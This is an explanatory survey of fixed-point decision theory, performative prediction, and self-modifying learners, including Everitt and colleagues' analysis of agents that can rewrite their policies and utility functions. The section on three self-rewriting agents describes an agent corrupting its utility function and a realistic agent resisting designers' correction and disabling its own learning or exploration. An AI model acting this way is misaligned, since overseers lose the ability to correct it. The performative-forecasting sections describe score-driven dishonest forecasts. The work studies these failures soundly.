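By 2024 Demski doubted that there was a good notion of a purely epistemic system, one that forms beliefs but does not act. The doubt arose in a discussion of how people might correct an AI system through feedback. A commenter proposed calling a system purely epistemic if it learns only from whether things are true or false, not from whether they are good or bad.

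Demski replied that this describes the feedback, not what the system learns from it. A rich enough set of hypotheses includes some that behave like agents, using their predictions as actions. If those predictions are accurate, feedback about truth cannot remove the hypotheses that make them. The commenter thought designers could avoid the problem by restricting the part that models the world to a simpler class of hypotheses, such as networks of probabilities, and leaving agency to the rest of the system. This might work if a restricted class can represent the world well enough.

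Demski also considered a stricter definition, on which no part of the system optimizes for anything except accuracy, and that optimization ignores the effects of the system's predictions. This applies the two-channel loss to every part of the system. It would make the system safer in some respects, since no part would try to change the world. But Demski did not endorse this design, because predictions have effects even if the system ignores them. If many people trusted such a system, it could unintentionally make harmful predictions that came true because people believed them. Demski would prefer a system that tells its users when several predictions could each make themselves true, leaves important choices to people, and takes some responsibility for the rest.

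The commenter illustrated such predictions with a system whose expectations about its own movements control those movements. Whether it expects to stand up or to stay seated, it does what it expects. Both expectations would be correct, so the system has no error to learn from, and something other than accuracy has to determine which one it has.

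## Choosing among self-confirming beliefs: fixed-point decision theory

A system that stands up whenever it expects to stand, and stays seated whenever it expects to sit, is right either way. In the AI Alignment Forum post *When wishful thinking works*, AlexMennen (2018) suggested that such an agent may as well adopt whichever self-confirming belief it prefers. AlexMennen credits the idea to Garrabrant, who argued that same year that decision theory might have to come before the theory of belief.

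Let f be the function that takes the credences an agent might hold and returns the probabilities that would result if it held them. For Alice, whose chance of promotion is 1 − x if her credence is x, f(x) = 1 − x. A belief fixed point is a set of credences that f leaves unchanged, so they are still correct after the agent allows for the effects of holding them. Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point if f is continuous, meaning that the resulting probabilities never jump as the credences gradually change. For a single proposition, the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal y = x, because f(0) can't be below 0, and ends on or below it, because f(1) can't be above 1. Since the graph is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and any point where they meet is a fixed point.

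There may be several fixed points. AlexMennen's example is an ailment that a placebo can cure, even in patients who know it is a placebo, as long as they believe it will work. A patient who expects a cure will be right, and so will one who expects none. Since both beliefs fit the evidence equally well, the patient may as well expect the cure and get better.

AlexMennen argues that an agent can't choose a belief that isn't a fixed point for the sake of its consequences. For example, Alice's chance of promotion would be highest, at 1, if her credence that she will be promoted were 0. But if she settles on 0 because she thinks it will get her promoted, then she really expects to be promoted. Her boss will notice that expectation, and her chance will fall to f(f(0)) = f(1) = 0.

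This argument applies to agents that choose using the same beliefs the world responds to. Alice could still gain from a pill that removed her confidence, along with her memory of taking the pill. She would then have a reason to take it but no reason of her own to hold the belief it gave her.

### Beliefs as maps

*FixDT*, short for fixed-point decision theory, develops the rule into a general theory. Demski's agent starts with a map b instead of the probability distribution that an ordinary Bayesian agent starts with. The map takes any distribution p that the agent might hold and returns the distribution that the agent thinks would be correct if it held p. Demski calls b the agent's "belief", but "map" is less confusing. The agent must then choose a distribution that satisfies two constraints.

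- Epistemic constraint: b(p) = p.
- Instrumental constraint: among the distributions that satisfy b(p) = p, choose one with the highest expected utility, calculated using p itself.

An agent that thinks its opinions influence nothing has a constant map, which returns the same distribution for every p. That distribution is the only fixed point, so it serves as an ordinary prior and leaves the agent nothing to choose. If a proposition has probability 0.6 whatever the agent thinks, then 0.6 is the only acceptable credence, even if a client would pay the agent to hold a credence of 0.9. The agent's goals affect its beliefs only when more than one belief would be correct.

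Caie's proposition L, "my credence in this proposition is not at least 1/2", has no fixed point because its map returns 1 for every credence below 1/2 and 0 for all others. Demski therefore requires maps to be continuous, and regards this as a limit on the agent's knowledge of itself. If the agent is slightly unsure what its own credence is, the map falls steeply from 1 to 0 without a break, and has a fixed point at about 1/2. Another option is Kakutani's theorem, which covers maps that return a set of values. At 1/2, the map then returns every number from 0 to 1, including 1/2 itself, so 1/2 counts as a fixed point. AlexMennen suggests also adding a tiny random error that the agent cannot observe, so that an agent with a credence near 1/2 can't tell whether L is true. Either way the agent remains coherent, whereas Caie had argued that accuracy might require incoherence.

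Maps can also represent partial opinions, and an agent can average them. Suppose b₁ adjusts any distribution so that a proposition X₁ has probability 1/5, changing as little else as possible, while b₂ conditions on X₁ and X₂ being both true or both false. An equally weighted average of the two has a fixed point that satisfies neither requirement, although Demski claims that the fixed points of any weighted average satisfy both. This fixed point assigns probability 0.1 to only X₁ being true and 0.9 to neither being true. Applying b₁ would raise the first figure to 0.2 and applying b₂ would lower it to 0, so the average is 0.1 again. An agent with these beliefs satisfies the epistemic constraint for its combined map but disagrees with both of the opinions it averaged.

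### Actions that follow from expectations

Demski combines choosing probabilities and choosing an act into one decision by letting the agent's body respond to its expectations. Suppose a robot's motor runs whenever the robot's credence that it will run is above 3/4. Certainty that the motor will run and certainty that it won't are both fixed points, so the robot starts the motor by choosing the first belief. On this view, an action is any part of the world that responds to the agent's credences. Demski compares fingers that type what their owner expects with troops who go where their general expects.

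Ordinary decision-making is then a special case. If an agent always acts as it believes it will, every probability distribution over its acts is a fixed point, and the one with the highest expected utility gives all the probability to the best act. AlexMennen points out that choosing among fixed points helps explain why players in games randomize. If an opponent knows a player's probabilities and responds optimally, a player who picks the best fixed point gets their preferred Nash equilibrium. It is less clear what happens when both players choose this way.

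*On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short forum post with a similar proposal, gives the example of self-confidence. People who think they are competent believe they can improve, so they work at it and become more competent, while people who think they are incompetent may not try. The post concludes that anyone who could predict themselves well enough would always do what they had decided to do. A commenter replied that one part of a person may make plans while another part prefers to stay in bed, and that predicting this doesn't prevent it. The reply seems right, because someone can choose a fixed point in which they get up early only if such a fixed point exists.

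### The puzzle cases again

Demski's essay does not discuss Greaves's cases, although a commenter raised two of them, but its constraints apply to them directly. Let x be Emily's credence that there is a child in front of her, and y her credence that each of the other children will come out. What she sees makes the first proposition certain whatever she believes, and each of the others has a chance of 1 − x/2. Her map is therefore

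b(x, y) = (1, 1 − x/2).

A fixed point must have x = 1, and so y = 1/2. Emily's evidence seems to support these credences, but none of the theories Greaves tested could recommend them. The bribe, with x = 0 and y = 1, fails the epistemic constraint because the map sends it to x = 1 and y = 1. This is true however many children are in the summerhouse and however Emily measures accuracy.

The constraint excludes the bribe because it doesn't allow trading one belief's accuracy for another's. With ten other children, Emily's expected loss is 2.5, whereas the bribe would have reduced it to 1. FixDT therefore can't be used to defend the idea that rational credences are the ones that lead to the greatest accuracy. In these cases its epistemic constraint accepts the same credences as Konek and Levinstein's evaluation of belief states and Joyce's ratifiability test. FixDT adds a way to choose when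 several sets of credences satisfy the constraint.

Alice's only option is 1/2, because 1 − x = x only there. For Bob, b(x) = x, so every credence in a successful jump is a fixed point. If surviving is worth 1 to him and falling is worth 0, the expected utility of credence x is x, so he should be certain of success. James gave the climber the same advice, which theories based on accuracy alone could not single out. Someone who thinks practical reasons should never influence belief may dislike Demski's answer, but would have to explain what else could decide between equally correct credences.

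Demski sees the epistemic constraint as quite different from the gradual deliberation that Greaves borrowed from Skyrms and Arntzenius, because gradual adjustment leads to one fixed point, whereas an agent following FixDT has to compare all of them. That requires an exhaustive search or some other method that is certain to find fixed points. Conditions that guarantee convergence from any starting point usually leave only one fixed point, so the agent would have nothing to choose between.

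### Learning what one can influence

An agent with an accurate map can make good use of its influence, but *FixDT* is pessimistic about whether an agent could learn the map. Learning matters because a robot that had to be told which motors respond to its expectations would be little better off than one with a fixed list of actions. The agent can't simply fit a curve to the probabilities that different credences produce, because it observes only outcomes. The epistemic constraint also limits which credences it can try.

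Demski imagines an agent that divides its confidence between the true map, which has a good and a bad fixed point, and a false map that moves every distribution halfway to the bad fixed point. If the agent gives the false map enough weight, the combined map has only the bad fixed point. The two maps agree at that point, so nothing the agent observes there can favour the true one.

Suppose a patient keeps falling ill, and a placebo works with probability 1 − (1 − x)² if the patient's credence in a cure is x. This true map has fixed points at 0 and 1. The false map returns x/2, so its only fixed point is 0. If the patient gives the true map weight w, the combined map always has a fixed point at 0, and has another at 1.5 − 0.5/w if w is more than 1/3.

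| Weight on the true map | Best available credence in a cure | Actual chance of a cure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A patient who starts with w = 0.4 adopts a credence of 0.25. At that credence, a cure has probability 0.4375 under the true map and 0.125 under the false map. If the placebo works, Bayes's rule raises w to 0.7, and the patient's prospects improve. But it is more likely to fail, which lowers w to 0.3. The only fixed point left is then 0, so the patient expects no cure and gets none. Both maps assign this outcome probability 1, so w stays at 0.3, and a single failure has permanently ended the patient's ability to benefit from the placebo.

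Demski compares the problem to a flaw in futarchy, a proposal for governing by prediction markets. A trader who bets enough money that a policy would be disastrous can prevent its adoption. Since nobody tries the policy, the prediction is never tested and the trader gets the money back.

A fixed point is attracting if the probability that results from a nearby credence is closer to the fixed point than the credence was, and repelling if it is further away. Suppose a robot's motor exaggerates the robot's expectations, so that a credence of 0.6 that the motor will run makes it run 80% of the time, and a credence of 0.4 makes it run 20% of the time. Then 1/2 is a repelling fixed point, and 0 and 1 are attracting. If the robot's credence is close to 1, the motor runs even more often than the robot expects, so hypotheses that pull its credence towards 1 gain weight. Hypotheses that hold it near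 1/2 do badly. Demski concludes that an agent can probably learn attracting fixed points but not repelling ones, which is a drawback if the repelling ones are better.

Attraction only helps an agent that gets near the fixed point. In the placebo example, 1 is attracting and 0 is repelling, but the unlucky patient is stuck at exactly 0. If something held the patient's credence at 0.01, cures would be almost twice as common as expected, and the true map would slowly regain weight. A commenter proposed such exploration. Demski replied that an agent that keeps to the epistemic constraint can explore only what it already believes to be fixed points, so exploration can't confirm one it didn't believe in. The commenter thought this no worse than an ordinary agent's ignorance, since nobody would ever find out if a handstand under the full moon with a burning banknote between one's toes would create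 utopia. Demski accepted the comparison and regarded the difficulty as an unwelcome fact about such situations rather than a decisive objection to FixDT.

Kosoy reviewed the essay more favourably and saw nothing wrong with keeping to attracting fixed points. Kosoy also sketched a version for repeated decisions, which the essay lacked. In this version, an agent watches two systems, each always in one of two positions. The agent thinks that it controls one system and that the other behaves like a fair coin, but it doesn't know which is which. Choosing an attracting fixed point makes the system it controls favour one position. If the first system has mostly been in one position and the second's record looks like coin tosses, the agent becomes more confident that it controls the first, and it uses this in later choices.

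The agent in Kosoy's sketch can learn because its hypotheses disagree about what it will see while it is exercising control, but the patient's two maps agree completely once the patient has given up. So the sketch gives some reason to expect that an agent can find out which parts of the world respond to it, at least if it starts out believing that something does. It doesn't show that an agent can recover from a false belief that nothing responds to it.

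Designers could also make the good fixed points attracting. Active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which animals move by predicting their own movements, includes a bias in those predictions towards success. A motor built on this principle would shift the robot's expectations towards the better outcome and act on the result, so that only the best acts would be fixed points. Demski objects that the motor would then need information about which outcomes are better, so it might as well make the decision itself, which would take us back to ordinary decision theory.

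### Forecasting a bank run

The bias could instead go into the agent's own probabilities. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts bank runs and knows that its forecasts can cause them. It publishes only forecasts it expects to be correct. If it expects several to be correct, it chooses the one with the fewest runs. Even so, there are about 5% more runs than it forecasts. Its honest reporters keep raising their figures, and runs become more common still. The executives therefore consider asking for forecasts 10% below the honest figure.

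Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, provide a formula that one can use to try out this policy. In their example, readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing a newspaper's forecast p, and the resulting chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1 and 0.9, which are attracting, and 0.6, which is repelling. FixDT would choose 0.1 for anyone who dislikes bank runs. A newspaper that keeps correcting its forecast to match what happens will drift to 0.9 if it starts above 0.6, and to 0.1 if it starts below.

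Suppose the newspaper has reached 0.9 and then always publishes the chance of a run produced by its last forecast, less 10%. Its fifth forecast falls below 0.6, and later forecasts decline until the newspaper is publishing 8.5% while the actual chance is 9.4%. The policy prevents many bank runs but leaves the forecasts slightly and permanently inaccurate. Demski has doubts about it. The published figures are no longer really probabilities, because nobody is trying to make them match what happens. Readers may also notice the discount and add it back, in which case the chance of a run stays at 0.9. Whether the bias works therefore depends on how the agent's beliefs are detected.

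Paying a forecaster according to a proper scoring rule encourages honest forecasts when the forecasts don't affect the outcome, but Oesterheld and colleagues show that it generally fails to do so when they do. Their formula gives the following expected losses under the quadratic score.

| Forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
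| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | **0.054** |

A forecaster who wants only a good score will announce that a run is certain. The announcement makes a run very likely, and it is also slightly dishonest, since the forecaster knows that the chance will be 94.6%.

The expected loss from a forecast x is f(x)(1 − f(x)) + (x − f(x))². The first term measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the truth. Near a fixed point, a small change in x barely affects the second term, but it changes the first at a rate of (1 − 2x) times the slope of f. So a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 can have the lowest loss only if f is flat there or x is 1/2. Alice's fixed point is 1/2, which is why the theories that Greaves tested gave her the intuitive answer. Suppose her chance were 0.8 − x instead (and zero for any x above 0.8). Her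 only fixed point would be 0.4, but those theories would recommend a forecast of about 0.43, which would make her chance about 0.37.

The same problem arises with every strictly proper scoring rule. For any such rule and any forecast that gives every outcome some probability, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a world in which that forecast is the only fixed point but another forecast scores better. They begin with a world like Bob's, where every forecast makes itself correct. Some of these forecasts score better than others, because outcomes are easier to predict when they are nearly certain. They then move the resulting probabilities very slightly towards the chosen forecast, so that no other forecast is exactly correct. This hardly changes the scores, so the better forecast remains better. They also prove that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth family of functions, the best-scoring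 forecast has probability zero of being a fixed point that gives every outcome some probability.

Oesterheld and colleagues use another example to show that the best-scoring forecast can be close to the probability it produces and still far from the only fixed point. Suppose the chance of an event is 0.024 + 0.97x when the forecast x is at most 0.8, and 0.8 when x is higher. The fixed point is 0.8, with an expected quadratic loss of 0.16. A forecast of 0 makes the chance 0.024 and has an expected loss of 0.024.

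With two possible outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence, a proper scoring rule can bring the best forecast as close to honesty as one likes. But the reward for accuracy must then vary enormously, perhaps from a few cents at probabilities near 1/2 to millions of dollars near 2/3. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In a simulation with five outcomes and 948 randomly generated worlds, the best forecast under the quadratic score was an average Euclidean distance of 0.10 from the probabilities it produced. These results show that knowingly inaccurate belief can arise with a single proposition, whereas Greaves's examples involved several at once.

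Oesterheld and colleagues instead recommend that the forecaster treat the probabilities produced by its last forecast as fixed, find the best forecast for those probabilities, and repeat. This is the one-way learning that Demski described, which ignores the second channel. Under suitable conditions, it settles on a fixed point that depends on the starting forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues have in mind AI systems built only to answer questions, and they see this as an advantage because the system is not steering the world towards a forecast it prefers. An agent using FixDT does steer the world towards the forecast it prefers. If the newspaper dislikes bank runs, its readers are better off when it chooses 0.1 than when it drifts to 0.9, but they would be worse off with a newspaper that chose its forecast after secretly betting against the bank.

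### Is the map causal?

An agent that follows FixDT never adopts a conclusion that its own map contradicts, so it seems to avoid the usual trouble with evaluating conclusions causally. But to work out b(p), it has to consider what would be true if it held p, even for many distributions p that it will never hold. *FixDT* allows different interpretations of that "if". A causal decision theorist can take the true map to describe what the agent's credences cause. Someone who thinks of probabilities as frequencies can take it as a calibration curve, a record of how often things turn out to be true when the agent gives them a certain credence. Demski calls the idea of a true map metaphysically questionable and would like to replace it.

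A calibration curve includes non-causal correlations, which matters in two of Greaves's cases. In the table, r is the probability, before Charlie takes account of her own choice, that her colleague scrambled the files.

| Case | Fixed points if the map is causal | Fixed points if the map is evidential |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Leap | Every credence | Every credence |
| Embezzlement | 1 in guilt, 1 − r/2 in each statement | 1 in guilt, 1/2 in each statement |
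| Arrogance | Whatever Dave starts with | 1/2 |
| Imps | 1 in C₀, 1/2 in each other child | 1 in C₀, 1/2 in each other child |

Dave's opinion of himself does not make him arrogant or modest, so his causal map is constant, and he repeats the mistake he made under the simple causal theory. The evidential map gives the intuitive answer in every case that has one. It avoids the mistake about Charlie's colleague that results from evidential decision theory (EDT), because the evidence of guilt is conclusive whatever Charlie believes.

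However, the evidential map allows a worse kind of wishful thinking. Suppose a gene protects people from a disease and also tends to make them confident that they have the gene, so that among people with credence x in having it, a fraction x do. Changing one's credence has no effect on one's genes, but the evidential map is still b(x) = x, as it was for Bob, so under FixDT everyone should be certain that they have the gene. This is the same mistake as leaving the kitten alone for fear of being infected already. The causal map avoids it by returning whatever probability the person's other evidence supports.

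So neither interpretation handles both Dave and the gene correctly. One could use the evidential map to decide which credences are acceptable and then compare those by what they would cause, as Greaves's deliberational theory combined a test of stability with a causal comparison. Dave would settle on 1/2. In the gene case, every credence would be acceptable and none would improve anyone's health, so people would have no reason to become more confident, but they would also have no guidance about which credence to hold.

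On the causal interpretation, FixDT still allows interventions on belief but restricts them. The agent imagines setting its credences to p, works out what the probabilities would then be, and keeps p as an option only if they equal p. For the engineer who has had a good inspection, the map returns 0.9 whatever she concludes, so 0.9 is her only option and her conclusion stays connected to the truth. Where a belief affects its subject matter, more than one option may remain, and the agent chooses among them by their effects, as it would choose any action.

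This restriction depends on the map being accurate. If Emily somehow acquired a map that returned 0 for the child in front of her, the bribe would be a fixed point and she would accept it. FixDT takes the map as given, just as older decision theories took credences as given, and has no rule for choosing a map. If the state of the world could depend on the agent's map as well as its credences, the agent would seem to need a further map from maps to maps, and then another above that. Demski lists this regress as an open problem.

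## Whether deliberate learning is self-modification

FixDT lets an agent choose its credences but not its map. If an agent could also choose how to respond to evidence, it would seem to be changing the procedure that produces its beliefs, which is self-modification.

1. An agent's learning procedure is whatever turns its evidence into beliefs and then into actions.
2. An agent that learns deliberately chooses among updates or inferences, guided by the beliefs and goals it has at the time.
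3. Its choice changes how later evidence will turn into beliefs and actions.
4. By choosing, it therefore changes its own learning procedure.

A fixed learner applies the same rule G every time. If bₜ is its belief state and eₜ₊₁ is the next piece of evidence, then

bₜ₊₁ = G(bₜ, eₜ₊₁).

A deliberate learner has a current update gₜ that it can replace. After each piece of evidence, a process of deliberation D selects the next update:

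bₜ₊₁ = gₜ(bₜ, eₜ₊₁)

gₜ₊₁ = D(bₜ₊₁, gₜ).

Suppose the engineer has credence 0.5 that the bridge is sound and a gauge that is right nine times in ten. With the earlier payoffs of 1 for a safe crossing and −4 for a collapse, she will cross only if her credence is above 0.8. Her first reading is good and her second is bad. Under the fixed rule, a good reading multiplies the odds that the bridge is sound by 9 and a bad one divides them by 9. Her credence rises to 0.9 and then falls back to 0.5, so she does not cross.

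Now suppose that after the first reading she begins to doubt the gauge and decides to treat later readings as right only six times in ten. The bad reading then divides the odds by 1.5, which leaves them at 6 to 1. Her credence is 0.86, and she crosses. Her decision about the gauge left her credence at 0.9 but changed how much the next reading would shift it.

### Folding the choices into one rule

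However, a single larger rule can describe everything the deliberate learner does. Suppose the engineer would come to doubt the gauge after a good first reading but not after a bad one. The rule can then be written as a table that lists her final credence for every pair of readings.

| Readings | Fixed learner | Deliberate learner |
|---|---|---|
| Good, good | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Good, bad | 0.50 | 0.86 |
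| Bad, good | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bad, bad | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The last column is a fixed rule F that maps a whole history of evidence to a belief: bₜ = F(e₁, …, eₜ). Under this description, the engineer modified nothing and merely ended up in the second row.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, take this view of ordinary reinforcement learning. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates how much reward each action will bring in each situation and revises the estimates as rewards come in, so what the agent does in a given situation changes over time. Everitt and colleagues still count the agent as following one policy, because a single function maps its entire history to its next action.

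The description also fits some learners that look more deliberate. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, consider a system whose feedback may be misleading in ways it cannot observe. An ordinary learner with parameters θ responds to an experience xₜ by the rule

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × ∇L(xₜ; θₜ),

where ∇L is the gradient of its loss and η sets the size of the step. Their system multiplies the step by a trust weight:

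θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η × w(xₜ) × ∇L(xₜ; θₜ).

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and depends on internal signs of how coherently the system has been learning, such as how much its policy has drifted. When the experimenters corrupted the rewards for a long stretch, average trust fell and then levelled off, and gradually recovered after the corruption stopped. The system in a sense decides how much to learn from each experience. But a fixed procedure computes w, so the system seems to have one learning rule with an extra term.

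The objection also exposes a gap in the third step of the argument. Almost any new belief affects what someone concludes from later evidence. Someone who learns that a gauge's battery is low will discount the next reading, and she can do so by conditioning, without changing her updating rule. So a choice isn't self-modification merely because it influences later learning.

Folding also helps to judge a series of choices together. If the gauge is in fact right nine times in ten throughout, the fixed learner in the table has an expected quadratic loss of 0.055 and the deliberate one 0.068. The table shows that the engineer doubts the gauge only after a favorable reading, though her doubt may have felt reasonable at the time.

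### Where folding fails

Taken without limits, the objection would apply even to systems that rewrite their own code. The Gödel machine, a theoretical agent designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, may rewrite any part of its source code once it has proved that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. Its later code depends on its original code and its observations, so one could also describe all its behavior in a single table. If that were enough to show that nothing had changed, no predictable system could ever modify itself, and the term "self-modification" would have no use.

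Everitt and colleagues classify the Gödel machine as self-modifying and Q-learning as not, based on the options each agent has. In their model, each action specifies both what the agent does in the world and which policy will choose its next action. An agent modifies itself if it specifies a policy other than its current one. This suggests that a deliberate learner modifies itself when it can choose the rule it will use to update on later evidence. The engineer who resolves to discount the gauge has done this, at least if her resolution is a choice and not a conclusion her old rule required. If she had only decided to take a third reading, she would have gained evidence and kept her rule.

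Sometimes an agent has no folded rule. Folding D into a larger rule assumes that D doesn't change. If the agent can revise D, the larger rule must include a rule for those revisions, and so on up to a rule that nobody can revise. A physical agent may have no such rule. Everitt and colleagues mention a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer. Two robots with identical designs and identical histories of observation could install different patches and then act differently, so no function from histories to actions describes them both. An outsider who knew about the patches could write a larger function, but it would describe the robots together with their surroundings.

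In other cases the larger rule exists but the agent doesn't represent it, partly because an agent cannot have a name for every policy it might follow. A policy specifies what to do after every possible history, including which policy to adopt next. Suppose there were N nameable policies, with N greater than 1, and two possible histories. There would be at least N × N ways of assigning next policies to histories, and each would be a different policy, so there would be more policies than names. A similar argument covers infinite collections. However, Everitt and colleagues prove that one may assume the best policy has a name.

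The more ordinary reason is that the agent is too small to work out every response in advance. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts a person playing a video game with an agent that is part of the world it acts in. The player can in principle hold the whole game in mind and never has to think about their own brain. The embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot store a fully accurate model of it, and it is made of parts that it could alter. The engineer's table has four rows for two readings but would have more than a million for twenty, so she has to work out her response to most histories when she reaches them. To decide well now, she needs to predict those responses without a complete table to consult.

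An observer can therefore often describe a deliberate learner as following one fixed rule, and the description may be correct. But it doesn't help an agent choose its next update when the agent doesn't know the rest of the rule.

### Learning procedures inside the policy

In *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, Schmidhuber (1994) describes a small system of this kind that he had built. The program runs for a single lifetime and tries to collect as much reward as it can. It selects instructions at random from a simple programming language, according to a table of probabilities. Most instructions do arithmetic, move data or act on the environment, but two raise or lower the probabilities in the table. A sequence of instructions can therefore change which instructions are likely in future, including the ones that change probabilities. The system has no separate module for learning,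 or for learning how to learn.

Most random changes to such a table will be useless or harmful, so the system needs a way of getting rid of them. It saves the old probabilities before each change and periodically checks whether reward has come in faster since. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, state the requirement as follows. Let R(t) be the total reward up to time t, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be the starting times of the changes still in force. Then

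R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

A change survives only if the average rate of reward since that change is higher than the average rate since every earlier surviving change. If the latest change fails this test, the algorithm restores the old probabilities and tests the change before it.

Suppose a system has earned 10 units of reward by time 100, when it makes a first change, and 30 units by time 200, when it makes a second. By time 300 it has earned 45. Its reward rate is 0.175 since the first change but 0.15 since the second, so the algorithm undoes the second change. It keeps the first because 0.175 exceeds the lifetime rate of 0.15.

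Time spent on learning counts against a change, because the measured time includes the system's computation. An early change also gets credit for later improvements it made possible. The system can postpone its evaluation, since the checks don't run until it executes an instruction that ends the current round of self-modification. This is useful when a good change takes a while to show benefits, though waiting uses up time.

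In the example, the second change may have been harmless, and the environment may have started giving less reward after time 200. If rewards decline steadily whatever the system does, the algorithm will undo every change, including the good ones, and if rewards rise steadily it will tend to keep the bad ones. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the system never has proof that a particular modification caused an improvement, since it cannot rerun the last hundred steps without the change. The test therefore compares rewards before and after a change, whereas a causal evaluation would compare what happened with what would have happened without the change.

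Schmidhuber describes the procedure that undoes changes as unmodifiable. The folding objection is in this sense true of the system by construction, because its top-level rule is fixed. Below that rule, though, the system does replace the procedures by which it learns. The rule also doesn't test for accuracy, so a change that filled the system's memory with falsehoods would survive if reward came in faster afterwards.

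### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

Everitt and colleagues ask what an agent would do if it could rewrite itself at will and understood the effects. They study changes to the agent's policy and to its utility function. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because its future self is more likely to achieve them if it still has them. Everitt and colleagues found that whether an agent tries to preserve its goals depends on how it calculates expected utility.

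Let uₜ be the agent's present utility function and uₜ₊₁ the one it will have after its next action. Let π be the policy it is evaluating and πₜ₊₁ the policy it will actually follow after that action. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. V is the value of the rest of the future, and E denotes an expectation.

- A hedonistic agent maximizes E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)], judging each future moment by the utility function it will have then.
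- An ignorant agent maximizes E[uₜ + γV(π)], judging the future by its present utility function but assuming that the policy π will go on choosing its actions, whatever it rewrites.
- A realistic agent maximizes E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)], judging the future by its present utility function and allowing for the policy it will actually have.

Their example is a chess program that receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. It finds a bug in the text interface that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the program earns 0.5 per move while it tries to win but would earn 0.1 if it stopped trying. If it replaces its utility function during the current move, it stops trying to win from the next move onward.

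| Agent | Value of keeping its goals | Value of rewriting them |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | **10** |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | **5** | 1.4 |

Only the hedonistic agent has an incentive to corrupt itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for this agent to adopt the utility function that returns 1 in every case. The ignorant agent has no reason to rewrite itself or to avoid doing so, and it may damage its own code by accident. The realistic agent still cares about chess and can predict that changing its goals would make it play worse, so it keeps them. Everitt and colleagues also prove that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every later policy it adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function, at least in the situations that actually arise. The agent may still make harmless changes, for instance to run faster.

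If the designers of a realistic agent specified the wrong utility function and want to correct it, the agent will resist. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want, it may modify itself to stop learning this. Designers also often make agents explore by occasionally trying actions that seem inferior, in case the agents' beliefs about the world are wrong. If an agent's current beliefs imply that exploring only lowers expected utility, it has a reason to modify itself to stop.

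### From goals to beliefs

These theorems concern changes to policies and goals. Everitt and colleagues assume that an agent's modifications do not affect its beliefs or observations, so their results cover changes of belief only by analogy. The analogy is good for the hedonistic agent. Suppose an agent evaluated a possible new credence using the credences it would have after adopting it. Under the quadratic score, an agent with a credence of 0.6 expects a loss of 0.24, whereas an agent that is certain expects a loss of 0. The agent would therefore minimize its expected loss by becoming certain of anything, which corresponds to adopting a utility function that always returns 1.

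For the other two agents, suppose the engineer has credence 0.6 that the bridge is sound, and a client offers her a reward worth 0.5 units of utility to raise it to 0.9. At 0.9 she would cross. An ignorant engineer would accept because she would count the reward but overlook the crossing. A realistic engineer would use her present credence to calculate that crossing is worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 4 = −1. The whole deal is worth −0.5, so she would turn it down. An agent that predicts how its new beliefs would make it act therefore has a motive to avoid distorting its beliefs, at least when bad beliefs lead to bad decisions.

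However, a large enough payment would outweigh that motive. If the client offered 2 units, a realistic engineer would accept. It is harder to keep Emily from taking her bribe, because the bribe is accuracy. She is fully realistic. She calculates with her present credences, correctly predicts what the other children will do, and takes the bribe. The assumption that observations do not depend on modifications rules out her situation, since the children respond to her state of mind.

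Goals and beliefs also differ in direction of fit. A realistic agent preserves its utility function because, judged by that function, preserving it is best, and the agent has no other standard to apply. If it preserved its *credences* for the same reason, it would never learn anything. What it has reason to preserve is a way of responding to evidence, such as conditioning, which is the best rule by Greaves and Wallace's theorem when its beliefs do not affect the facts. (Whether an agent would really keep its own way of forming beliefs is the subject of tiling results.)

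Exploration is perhaps the most worrying case to carry over, because the agent doesn't want a false belief. An agent that is confident in a mistaken picture of the world may remove the experiments that would correct it, sincerely expecting to lose nothing. It is then stuck, as was the patient who gave up on the placebo without modifying anything.

### Systems that write their own updates

A computer program can do something that Schmidhuber's one-life learner could not: copy itself, change the copy and compare the two. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, used this to train language models to choose their own updates. Their system, SEAL, gives a model some new material, such as a passage of text. The model writes a "self-edit", which may be a list of statements that follow from the passage, or a choice of training settings. Ordinary training on the self-edit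 (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT) then turns the weights θ into new weights:

θ′ = SFT(θ, self-edit).

The updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop tries several self-edits, each on a separate copy of the model, and trains the model to write self-edits more like the ones that worked best.

The first experiment used passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly after learning from one passage at a time or from 200 together.

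| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
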